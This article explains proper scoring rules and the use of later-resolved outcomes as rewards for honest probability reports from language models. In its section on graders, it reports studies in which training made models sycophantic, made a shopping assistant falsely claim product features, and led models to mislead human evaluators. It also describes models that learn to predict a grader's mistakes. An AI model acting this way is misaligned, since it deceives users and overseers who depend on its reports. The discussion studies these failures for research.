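# Proper scoring rules and later-resolved outcomes as rewards for honest model reports

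## Rewarding what a grader believes and rewarding what happens

A proper scoring rule is a formula that scores a stated probability against the observed outcome, so that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they really hold. A meteorologist proposed the first well-known rule in 1950 to evaluate weather forecasts, and statisticians later worked out the general theory. AI developers now also use these rules as rewards in training. A language model states how probable an event is, and once the outcome is known, the score determines how training adjusts the model. The reward then depends on what happened, whereas much other training of language models relies on someone's judgement of an answer.

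In a hypothetical case, an analyst asks a model how likely a company's drug is to succeed in a trial that will report next year. Based on the results of many earlier trials of similar compounds, the model believes the probability of success is 30%. This is its credence. The probability it states in its answer is its report, which may differ from its credence. The person grading the answer has read mostly the company's announcements and puts the probability at 80%.

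Suppose the reward is minus the squared distance between the report and a target. The grader, who must decide today, uses 0.8 as the target. If the trial's result is used instead, the target is 1 for success or 0 for failure. The last column below gives the model's expected reward, given its credence of 30%.

| Report | Reward from the grader today | Expected reward from the result next year |
|---|---|---|
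| 30% | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| 80% | 0 | −0.46 |

The grader's reward is highest for a report of 80%, whatever the model knows about earlier trials. It would still be highest there if the model's credence were 5%. Real graders are less rigid. They read the model's reasons and sometimes change their minds, which helps when the reasons are sound and the grader can check them. But this also means a persuasive answer can mislead them. Flattery and argument can't change the trial's result, because the answer's wording doesn't affect what happens to the patients.

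### How training turns a reward into behaviour

A language model does not store one fixed answer to a question. It assigns a probability to every possible output, and each run draws one of them. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities: the developers draw outputs, compute a reward for each, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that better-rewarded outputs become more likely. In a policy-gradient method, where "policy" means the model's distribution over outputs, the adjustment follows the direction

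$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* a sampled output, θ the weights, and π_θ(*y* | *x*) the probability the model gives that output. *J* is the average reward, *R* the reward of the sampled output, and *b* a baseline. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction of change in the weights that would make *y* more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction if *R* exceeds *b* and in the opposite direction if *R* is below *b*.

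A common baseline comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws several outputs for the same question and compares each reward with the others. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used GRPO in *Future-as-Label* to train a model on news events, with four outputs per question and the group's mean reward as the baseline. For the drug trial, the method might draw reports of 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%. If the trial fails, the squared-distance rewards are −0.04, −0.09, −0.36 and −0.64, with a mean of about −0.28, so the update makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. Under the grader's reward, the same answers receive −0.36, −0.25, −0.04 and 0, so the update does the opposite.

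The formula contains no term for the model's credence. In this example, the failed trial gave a report of 20% a higher reward than a report of 30%, though the model's evidence supported 30%. Reporting 30% gets the highest reward only on average over many questions. If drugs with this sort of record succeed three times in ten, reports below 30% lose more on the successes than they gain on the failures.

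### What graders reward

Developers seldom have a person grade every output. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected people's rankings of model outputs and used them to train the model further by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, a second model, the reward model, learns to score each output. The further one output's score is above another's, the higher the predicted probability that raters prefer it. The scores summarise the raters' preferences, including their errors.

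In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived when training increases sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. They consider training that maximises the learned reward *r* while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. At its optimum, this training multiplies each output's original probability by e^(β*r*) and rescales the results, where a larger β means stronger optimisation. Agreement with false beliefs therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(β*r*) than correcting ones. When optimisation is weak, it is enough to compare their average rewards. The size of the shift also depends on how often the original model agreed, because training has few agreeing answers to amplify if the model almost always corrected the user.

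An experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how far this can go. Like the model in the drug case, a shopping assistant had better information than its customer, because only the assistant could see a product's features. After training for user satisfaction, a small Llama model claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted in 67.9% of the cases where the feature was absent, up from 11.8%. Where the assistant's data did not specify the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The experimenters also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the first token of a multiple-choice answer. These estimates lost less accuracy than the claims did, and the experimenters conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, though its grasp of the truth had declined little. First-token probabilities are a rough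 measure of belief, and the models were small, but the change in the claims is too large for either caveat to explain away.

A companion experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings given at the end of the conversation with ratings given after the evaluator had seen how the purchase turned out. The researchers scored the customer's benefit as −1 if the product lacked what the customer required and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Under immediate ratings, satisfaction rose through training while average benefit fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. With ratings after the outcome, both rose. A language model played the customers and evaluators and simulated the outcomes in training, so the result isolates the effect of feedback timing but provides little evidence about how well real-world outcomes would work as rewards.

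Human evaluators are vulnerable to the same failure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF (2024)*, the rate at which people misjudged the model's programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after training, and approval rose without a matching gain in correctness. When the experimenters replaced the training reward with one without its flaws, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often. This indicates that the reward caused the problem, not the training algorithm.

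Human ratings can still make models more truthful, as Ouyang and colleagues found with theirs. When raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, rewards based on their judgement mostly agree with rewards based on the facts. In the drug trial example, no rater can yet tell which answers are good.

### Resolution, truthfulness and honesty

To use the trial's result as a reward, the developers need a question about a future outcome and a way, fixed in advance, to determine the answer. For example, they could ask whether the company will report by a given date that the drug met the trial's main goal. Resolution refers to both when and how the outcome becomes known and is recorded. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting systems, includes the resolution criterion and date in its definition of a forecasting question, along with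 the condition that the forecaster may use only information from before the forecast.

A person or, often, a language model still has to read the later news and record each outcome as "yes" or "no". According to Turtel and colleagues, this resolver differs from a grader because a model that judges answers today works from the same information as the forecaster, while a resolver has the later evidence and never sees the forecast. Its mistakes therefore cannot depend on how the answer reads. But they can be systematic, and not merely the noise that Turtel and colleagues describe. If a resolver regularly records announced plans as completed ones, a forecaster trained on its records will learn to predict that error too.

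The distinction between noisy and predictable mistakes comes from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which also defines truthful and honest answers. An answer is truthful if what it says is true. It is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, meaning the value that the speaker considers most probable. In the paper's example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate. When they wrongly report an offside and he repeats the call, he is honest but the call is false. A second referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct report. He is also honest but wrong, this time because his picture of the world is faulty.

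Suppose now that an infallible video review checks every call after the match and the referee earns a reward for each correct one. He can't aim at the truth directly, so he does best by calling what he thinks most likely. A reward for truthfulness therefore favours honesty, even from a referee who is often mistaken. If a fallible assessor replaces the video review and makes random mistakes, the referee still does best to call what he believes. But if the mistakes follow a pattern he can learn, he earns more by calling what the assessor will think. Friedl and colleagues call a system that does this an evaluation simulator. They prove that, for an idealised agent that performs optimally under every change in its environment, learnable mistakes in the training feedback always produce an evaluation simulator. The grader who trusts company announcements makes learnable mistakes.

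### Calibration and the origins of the idea

A review can show whether a referee's offside call was right or wrong. A report of 30% is harder to check. It is honest if 30% is the model's credence, but the outcome of a single trial can't show that the number is false. Stated probabilities can, however, be tested over many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a probability of 70% happen.

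The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups forecasts into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. Suppose a model makes ten forecasts about drug trials. It gives five trials an 80% chance of success, and three succeed (60%), so the gap is 0.2. It gives the other five a 30% chance, and one succeeds (20%), so the gap is 0.1. Each bin holds half the forecasts, so the ECE is 0.15. With only five forecasts in a bin, chance alone can easily produce gaps this large, so a reliable estimate needs far more forecasts.

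A forecaster can also easily get a low ECE without telling wet days from dry ones. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) lists ten occasions on which a forecaster stated a probability of rain, and rain fell on three. Saying 30% every time would have given an ECE of zero. Brier's own measure adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Because this measure, unlike the ECE, rewards telling one occasion from another, the actual forecasts score 0.19 and the constant forecast 0.42. (For a yes-or-no question, many authors now count only one of the two errors, which halves both figures.)

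Brier, who worked at the United States Weather Bureau, had a concern close to the one about graders. He observed that under the verification systems of the time, a forecaster could find it easier to study the scoring system than the weather, and would then forecast something other than what he expected. This was known as "hedging" or "playing the system", and Brier wanted a score that gave no reason to do it. Good (1992), in *Rational Decisions*, a reprint of a 1952 paper, suggested a method to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and linked it to information theory. The logarithmic score descends from that method. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage characterised the whole family of proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, made his result rigorous and extended it to forecasts of continuous quantities.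 They describe the rules' purpose as encouraging forecasters to make careful assessments and to be honest.

Developers of language models first applied the idea to mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer at once, without a rater. Turtel and colleagues at Lightning Rod Labs, reporting on their company's own method, extended such checkable rewards to events that resolve later, using the logarithmic score as the reward. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, their model's ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Xu and colleagues note that language models that forecast are often poorly calibrated, which left room for improvement.

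Using scored outcomes to reward honest reports from AI models raises two questions. The first is when the reward favours an honest report. This was the only question for Brier and Savage, who could assume a forecaster that already held beliefs and wanted a good score. The answer is clear when the outcome becomes known in time and does not depend on the forecast, and less clear when either condition fails. The second question is whether a model trained on scored outcomes reports what it believes or has only learned to produce numbers that score well. It arises because training shapes the forecaster itself. Friedl and colleagues point out that a developer wants honest answers from a deployed model in conversations that will never be scored, and they prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee such answers.

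## Why a proper scoring rule makes the true credence the best report

Take a question with two possible outcomes, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster with credence *p* states a report *q* and receives a reward *S*(*q*, *x*). The forecaster does not know *x* when reporting, so the quantity to compare between reports is the expected reward, weighted by the forecaster's own credence:

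$$S(q;p)=p\,S(q,1)+(1-p)\,S(q,0).$$

The rule is proper if *S*(*p*; *p*) ≥ *S*(*q*; *p*) for every *p* and *q*, so that no report *q* has a higher expected reward than the forecaster's credence *p*. It is strictly proper if every report other than *p* has a lower expected reward. The condition must hold for every *p* because the person who sets the reward does not know what the forecaster believes.

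For the Brier score, the penalty is (*q* − *x*)². Its expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p-2pq+q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the penalty due to uncertainty about the outcome, and it is the same for every report. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. A forecaster with a credence of 70% therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%. The last figure is 0.30 because the forecaster expects a report of 100% to receive a penalty of 1 three times in ten and no penalty otherwise.

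The log score pays ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. The slope of the expected reward is

$$\frac{d}{dq}\Big[p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q)\Big]=\frac{p-q}{q(1-q)},$$

which is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when it is above. Moving the report towards the credence always helps. With a credence of 70%, the expected reward is −0.61 for reporting 70% and −0.76 for 90%. For 100% it is minus infinity, because the forecaster gives some chance to an outcome that the report rules out.

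Rewarding the forecaster with the probability placed on whatever happened, which is *q* for "yes" and 1 − *q* for "no", encourages exaggeration. The expected reward is (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*, which is linear in *q*, so an extreme report maximizes it. The best report is 100% for any credence above one half and 0% for any credence below it. With a credence of 70%, for example, the expected reward is 0.58 for the honest report and 0.70 for a report of 100%. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between *q* and *x* has the same flaw, because it equals 1 minus this reward.

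Gneiting and Raftery describe the same failure for forecasts of continuous quantities, where a forecaster whose belief is a bell curve can expect a higher score by reporting a narrow uniform distribution around its peak. Scoring the logarithm of the probability density at the observed value makes the rule proper. They cite a 1979 result by the statistician José Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, any proper score for such forecasts that depends only on this density must be its logarithm, up to scale and a term that the report cannot affect.

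### Building a score from a convex function

The Brier and log scores are two members of a large family, and one picture explains all of them. Draw a convex function *G* over the interval from 0 to 1, that is, a curve that bends upwards. For a report *q*, draw the tangent to the curve at *q*. The reward is the height of this line at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it does not:

$$S(q,x)=G(q)+G'(q)(x-q).$$

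Because the tangent line at *q* is straight, the expected reward is its height at *p*, namely *G*(*q*) + *G*′(*q*)(*p* − *q*). A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so this height is at most *G*(*p*), which the forecaster can achieve by reporting *p*. If the curve has no straight segments, *p* is the only report that achieves this maximum.

With *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), the formula gives the negative Brier score. The tangent at 0.9 has height −0.09 and slope 0.8, so its height at 0.7 is −0.25, the expected reward calculated above, while the curve's height at 0.7 is −0.21. The log score comes from *G*(*p*) = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), the negative of Shannon's entropy.

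The construction also works in reverse, so every proper rule can be built from a convex function, subject to a technical condition about infinite scores. Under a proper rule, the expected reward for any fixed report is a straight line in *p*. The honest forecaster's expected reward is the highest of these lines at each point, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general characterisation for finitely many outcomes in 1956, well before Savage's paper. Gneiting and Raftery credit both with the theorem.

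### A score as a bundle of bets

A construction that the statistician Mark Schervish published in 1989 shows more directly what a forecaster loses by misreporting. Suppose someone sells tickets that each pay 1 if the event happens, at every price between 0 and 1. Reporting *q* commits the forecaster to buy every ticket priced below *q* and no others. For a forecaster with credence *p*, a ticket at price *c* has an expected profit of *p* − *c*. A forecaster who reports honestly therefore buys every ticket with a positive expected profit and none with a negative one.

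If a forecaster with a credence of 70% reports 90%, the extra purchases are the tickets priced between 0.7 and 0.9, and each loses money on average. With a uniform weight of 2 on all prices, the total expected loss is

$$\int_{0.7}^{0.9}2(c-0.7)\,dc=0.04,$$

the same as the Brier cost (0.9 − 0.7)². The total payoff of the tickets is 2*qx* − *q*², which equals *x* − (*q* − *x*)². Apart from the *x* at the front, which the report cannot change, this is the negative Brier score.

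Other proper rules put different weights on the prices. The weight at each price is the curvature of *G* there. For the log score, this is 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. A rule is strictly proper only if every interval of prices carries some weight. If there were no tickets between 70% and 90%, all reports in that range would earn the same score.

Each price can also stand for a decision. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, a tutorial by Wang and Yu (2026), gives the example of a commuter who can ride, which is worth 4 in any weather, or walk, which is worth 10 on a clear day and 2 in snow. Walking is better as long as the probability of snow is below 75%. If a forecaster's reward is whatever the commuter gets by following the forecast, the rule is proper, but it has only one threshold, so a forecaster who believes 80% loses nothing by reporting 99%.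 The Brier and log scores put weight on every threshold, so the forecaster does better in expectation by reporting 80%. This makes them useful when the developer does not know the user's threshold.

### How the Brier, log and spherical scores differ

Every strictly proper rule makes the true credence the best report, so the choice between them depends on how they score other reports. The spherical score, a third standard rule, divides the probability placed on the actual outcome by the length of the forecast vector. This division removes the incentive to exaggerate that the undivided reward creates. Under any smooth rule, a report that differs from the credence by a small amount ε lowers the expected score by about half the curvature of *G* times ε².

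| Score | Reward if the event happens | Possible rewards | Cost of a small error ε at a credence of 50% | Cost at a credence of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (negative) | −(1 − *q*)² | −1 to 0 | ε² | ε² |
| Log | ln *q* | −∞ to 0 | 2ε² | 50.5ε² |
| Spherical | *q*/√(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²) | 0 to 1 | 1.4ε² | 0.5ε² |

Doubling a score doesn't change its incentives, so the useful comparison is along each row. The log score penalizes a small misreport about 25 times as heavily near certainty as at even odds. The Brier score penalizes it equally everywhere, and the spherical score penalizes it less near certainty. These differences matter most for rare events. If an engineer believes that a part has a 1% chance of failing but reports 0.01%, the expected penalty is about 0.0001 under the Brier score and 0.036 under the log score. The difference between those two probabilities can change whether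 a user decides to insure against the failure.

Under the log score, a single report of zero for an event that then happens brings an infinite loss, which no later success can offset. The Brier and spherical scores are bounded, so one mistake has a limited effect and a sponsor can know the largest possible payment in advance. Of the three, only the Brier score is symmetric, meaning that reporting 90% with a credence of 70% brings the same expected loss, relative to an honest report, as reporting 70% with a credence of 90%. Savage proved that under any proper rule for a yes-or-no event with this symmetry, that loss is proportional to the squared difference between the report and the credence.

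### What a right-or-wrong reward elicits

Many training rewards are simpler than any of these. They give 1 if the model names the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for naming an answer equals the model's credence in it, so the model does best by naming the answer it considers most likely (the mode). A model with credences of 40%, 35% and 25% in three candidate answers should name the first, as should a model with 99% credence in it, so the reward cannot distinguish the two. Such a reward can favour honest answers, as it did for the referee, but it gives the model no reason to disclose how probable its answer is.

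Impossibility results for the mode do not rule out rewarding the most likely answer from a finite list, because they concern real-valued quantities with a probability density, such as tomorrow's temperature measured without rounding. *The mode functional is not elicitable* (Heinrich, 2014) showed that no scoring rule makes the mode, the peak of the density, the best report for such quantities in general. A right-or-wrong reward fails because the chance of naming the exact value is zero. Rewarding every guess within one degree also fails, because the best guess is then the centre of the most probable two-degree interval, which can lie away from the peak if the distribution is lopsided. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) extended the result to continuous densities with a single peak.

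Some quantities can't be elicited by any scoring rule, even for yes-or-no events. Suppose a developer wants only the variance *p*(1 − *p*), as a measure of the model's uncertainty. Wang and Yu prove that no rule can elicit it from the outcome. The variance is 0 both when the event is certain to happen and when it is certain not to, so a report of 0 would have to be the best one after either outcome. It would then also be the best report at a credence of 50%, where the variance is 0.25. The developer has to ask for the probability and calculate the variance from it.

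### The conditions behind the guarantee

The proofs above rest on four assumptions, and each can fail in practice.

The argument assumes that the forecaster maximises the expected score, but a given forecaster may not have that aim or be able to carry it out. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the threshold construction to examine this in language models. On artificial problems with known answers, they asked models for a probability and, separately, for decisions at nine different thresholds. A consistent maximiser would switch decisions exactly at its stated probability. The models generally estimated probabilities with reasonable accuracy but sometimes failed to turn them into the right decisions. Even when the prompt supplied the probability, GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the matching action only 87% to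 90% of the time, though it did so reliably with medium reasoning effort. Describing a scoring rule in a prompt may therefore have less effect than the theory suggests. Training instead adjusts the weights, and does not need the model to do the calculation.

This result assumes that the report does not affect the event. If it does, the true credence *p* changes with the report *q*, and the forecaster can gain by choosing a report that makes the outcome easier to predict.

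*The resolver records the outcome correctly.* If it records the wrong outcome 10% of the time at random, a forecaster with a credence of 70% should report the probability of a recorded "yes", which is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. Random errors didn't change the referee's best call, but they do pull reported probabilities towards 50%. A developer who knows the error rate can reverse the calculation and recover the 70%.

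*Whether the forecaster receives the score does not depend on the outcome.* Suppose the developer pays the score with probability *a* if the event happens and *b* if it does not, and pays nothing otherwise. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report becomes

$$q=\frac{ap}{ap+b(1-p)}.$$

If the developer scores every failure but only half of the successes, a forecaster who is 70% confident of success gets the best expected score by reporting about 54%, which is their probability of success among the scored cases.

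The same formula shows why random auditing works. If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel and the best report is *p*. A developer who can resolve only one question in twenty can score a random twentieth of them, which reduces the expected reward for every report to a twentieth. Multiplying the scores by twenty restores the expected reward, though rewards then vary more from question to question. The developer can also check important questions more often, as long as the selection carries no information about the outcome and does not depend on the report. If bold forecasts were audited more often, a forecaster could avoid penalties by being vague.

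Some common ways of summarising scores break this condition. Meteorologists often divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made. The divisor depends on the outcomes, so some outcomes count for more than others. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

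Averaging scores can reward forecasters for skipping questions if they can choose which ones to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%. Even a perfect forecast on such a question has an expected penalty above 0.16, which would worsen the average. Requiring an answer to every question fixes this. They also prove that the rule the forecasting site Good Judgment Open then used was not proper, and that a forecaster with correct beliefs could sometimes improve the expected score by entering a much higher probability.

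### Risk aversion and payment in lottery tickets

People who receive their score in money may not maximise its expected value. Suppose the payment is 1 − (*q* − *x*)² dollars. A report of 50% earns 75 cents whatever happens, while the honest report for a credence of 70% earns 91 cents if the event happens and 51 cents if it doesn't. The honest report has the higher average, 79 cents, but a cautious person may give up some of that average for a safer payment. If someone values money in proportion to its square root, their best report for a credence of 70% is about 65%.

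Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, remove this problem by letting the score determine the chance of winning a prize of fixed size. The experimenter draws a random number, and the forecaster wins if the prediction error is smaller than that number. If the error is squared and the number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of winning is 1 − (*q* − *x*)². Only two results are possible, so it no longer matters how the forecaster values the amounts in between. Anyone who prefers winning to losing does best by reporting *p*, which maximises the overall chance of winning. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people's reports were closer to the true probability than when they were paid the quadratic score directly. Each participant used both methods, but Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same advantage when each participant used only one.

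Policy-gradient training raises the average reward, so it is risk-neutral unless the developers transform the rewards in a way that makes it risk-averse. The lottery method matters for AI mainly because it also solves a problem with contests.

### Contests for the best score

Most forecasters outside laboratories compete for a rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers two forecasters who give the same event credences of 80% and 90%, with a prize for the better score. If both report honestly, the one who believes 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens. This raises her chance of winning to 80%, even though the exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0225.

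Andrew Landgraf, who won the 2017 contest on the site Kaggle to predict American college basketball results, told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize. A contest can also fail to reward the best forecaster when every contestant is honest. In a 2018 version of their paper, Witkowski and colleagues warned that a perfect forecaster may have no chance of winning. For example, if two rivals forecast a 0% and a 100% chance of heads on a fair coin toss, the correct forecast of 50% always loses to one of them. A developer who tests many models on a few questions and keeps the top scorer runs the same risk of selecting an overconfident one, even if no model behaves strategically.

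Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic way of picking the winner can make honesty strictly best for everyone. Their alternative picks the winner by lottery. With *n* forecasters and a proper score *R* between 0 and 1, forecaster *i* wins with probability

$$f_i=\frac1n+\frac1n\Big(R_i-\text{average score of the others}\Big).$$

These probabilities add up to 1, and each forecaster's chance of winning rises linearly with her score. The others' scores, which she can't influence, are only subtracted. Dividing by the total of all scores would also give valid probabilities, but it would bring back the outcome-dependent weights that make skill scores improper. In the example, the forecaster who believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

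The method's weakness, also visible in the figures, is that a lottery on one event is close to a coin toss however skilled the forecasters are. When there are many events, the paper proposes running a separate lottery on each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The probability that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize then approaches 1 as the number of events grows. Honesty remains strictly best if the forecasters regard the events as independent, so that learning about one would not change their credences in the others.

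### What people do when they see the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the lottery-ticket method produces honest reports in practice. They told students the probability that a randomly chosen urn was the red one and then asked for that probability. The students had nothing to estimate, so any other number was a misreport. The prize was $8, and they paid for only a few of the answers. All groups learned that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. One group also saw the chance of winning with each urn for every possible report.

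The students who saw these figures misreported 41.5% of the time, against 21.7% for those who did not. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Misreports in the informed group tended towards 50%. In another group, which learned the figures gradually from feedback after each round, the rate rose from 21.7% at the start to 34.2% by the last two rounds. Individual attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. This fits the theory behind the lottery method, but the theory does not explain the bias. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards 50%, using the original data rather than a new experiment.

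The payoffs may explain the pull towards the centre. When the true probability of red is 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these chances to 91% and 51%. A student sees a gain of 15 points against a loss of 5, and has to weight the gain by 20% and the loss by 80% to discover that honesty is better. The false report lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%. When the experimenters supplied a calculator that did the weighting, the pull towards the centre disappeared, although 32.5% of reports were still false. These results are compatible with those of Hossain and Okui, who compared two payment methods and did not test whether showing people the numbers helped.

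Under any smooth proper scoring rule, the expected score is nearly flat around the honest report, because the expected loss from a small misreport grows with the square of its size. A system that learns only from scores therefore has to detect a small difference in noisy data. For events with a true probability of 70%, reporting 80% worsens the Brier score by an average of 0.01 per question. On any one question, though, the 80% report scores 0.05 better than the honest one if the event happens and 0.15 worse if it doesn't. It takes roughly 340 independent questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

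## Training language models on forecasting questions that have resolved

Early training on outcomes worked by imitation. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built a system that collected relevant articles and then used them to estimate a probability. For each question, the model wrote several pieces of reasoning, each ending in a forecast. As Turtel and colleagues explain in *Future-as-Label*, Halawi's team then used the Brier score to select the best reasoning and fine-tuned the model on it.

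Training a model on only its best-scoring answers uses the outcome but discards the size of the errors. Suppose a model gives two answers, 60% and 95%, to each of many questions about events that happen seven times in ten. The 95% answer scores better whenever the event happens. If developers always keep the better answer, 95% will be the answer in 70% of their training examples, although its expected penalty is higher (0.27 against 0.22). Contests for the best score encourage exaggeration for the same reason, so this method needs a further safeguard. Reinforcement learning with a proper score uses the size of each error in the update.

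### From a news article to an update of the weights

*Future-as-Label* describes a full pipeline of this kind. In an invented example using the drug trial, the developers freeze a collection of dated news at 1 November 2024. One article says a company expects its trial results before the end of the year. A language model reads the article and writes a question with a deadline: will the company report by 31 December that the drug met the trial's main goal?

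The model in training, called the predictor, receives the question and only those articles with a clear publication date of 1 November or earlier. In each of four independent attempts, it reasons in writing and then gives a probability. The developers limit the probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9% so that a single mistake can't produce an infinite loss under the log score.

The resolver, here Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the later news and records whether the company made the announcement. Suppose the trial failed. As with the squared-distance rewards, the training algorithm compares each answer's log score with the group's mean, so the lower forecasts become more likely and the higher ones less likely. (Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, but these developers omit that step because it can distort the forecasts.) The update applies to every word of an answer,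 including the reasoning. If the low forecasts came from checking how often similar drugs succeed and the high ones from quoting the chief executive, the update makes that check more common. One failed trial is weak evidence that the check helps, but over thousands of questions, ways of reasoning that predict outcomes receive higher rewards.

The predictor should see each question only once. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* that training on the same questions repeatedly led to severe overfitting, because the model learned the answers. They therefore trained on each question once, in date order.

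*Future-as-Label* discards questions that the resolver can't settle with high confidence. This can bias the forecasts if successes are easier to confirm than failures. Suppose the resolver settles 95% of the successful trials but only 60% of the failed ones, because some companies never mention a failure. By the formula for scores that depend on the outcome, the best report for a drug with a 30% chance of success is 40%. Recording "no" whenever the deadline passes without an announcement would avoid this, but it would also count unreported successes as failures. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that their automated pipeline may introduce biases and gaps in coverage, but they do not measure them.

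### Why past events can stand in for the future

Waiting for real outcomes would make training very slow, so developers use events from after the model's knowledge cutoff. A model whose training text ends in June 2024 has no record of what happened that December. The argument for proper scoring rules still applies, because it compares expected scores under the forecaster's own uncertainty, whether or not the event has already happened. Training can therefore cover months of news in a few days of computing. The 2025 project took about three days on eight graphics processors.

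Training on resolved questions works only if no information about the outcome reaches the model before it makes its forecast. Xu and colleagues distinguish feature leakage, in which the material supplied with the question includes information from after the forecast date, from parametric leakage, in which the model already learned the outcome in earlier training.

If the outcome of a training question leaks to the model, the scoring rule is still proper, and a model that has seen the result and reports 99% is honest. But training then rewards the model for spotting giveaways and answering with near certainty, and neither helps it forecast events that haven't resolved yet. A leak in the test questions also inflates the model's measured skill.

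The safest protection against parametric leakage is to use events that took place after the model's weights became public. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with GLM-4.5-Air, whose weights were released on 28 July 2025, and its first forecast date was 1 August. *Future-as-Label* has weaker protection. Its training forecasts end in January 2025 and its test forecasts begin that February, but the model it used, Qwen3, wasn't released until April. The paper's claim that the events fall after the model's knowledge cutoff may well be right, but the release date can't confirm it.

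Feature leakage often comes from search engines, which may return a page with its original date even though someone has since added the result. For the 2025 project, Turtel and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model to flag test questions whose articles contained information that nobody should have had on the forecast date, and removed them.

Even rare leaks matter when scores are close. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* discusses a test on past events in which an AI system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the median of a panel of top human forecasters. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. If a leak reduces the penalty on a question from 0.11 to almost zero, leaks in fewer than 3% of the questions would account for the system's whole lead.

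The choice of questions can also introduce hindsight. Suppose developers collect resolved questions in March, and one asks whether a minister will resign before December. The minister must already have resigned, because the question can't resolve to "no" until December. All questions of this type in the collection therefore have the answer "yes", and a model can learn that pattern without learning to forecast resignations. To avoid this problem, Turtel and colleagues tested their model only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

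Automatically written questions carry a similar risk when the model that writes them has read about the outcome. *Curating the Future*, which presents the forecasting model OpenForecaster, describes about 52,000 questions made from 250,000 news articles. Training on the unfiltered questions made models worse, because the questions contained artefacts that taught shortcuts. In one unfiltered set, about 40% of the examples included the answer in their text. After a second model filtered and rewrote the questions, training on them improved the models. Writing questions only from news before the forecast date, as in *Future-as-Label*, prevents this type of leak.

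### What the training experiments found

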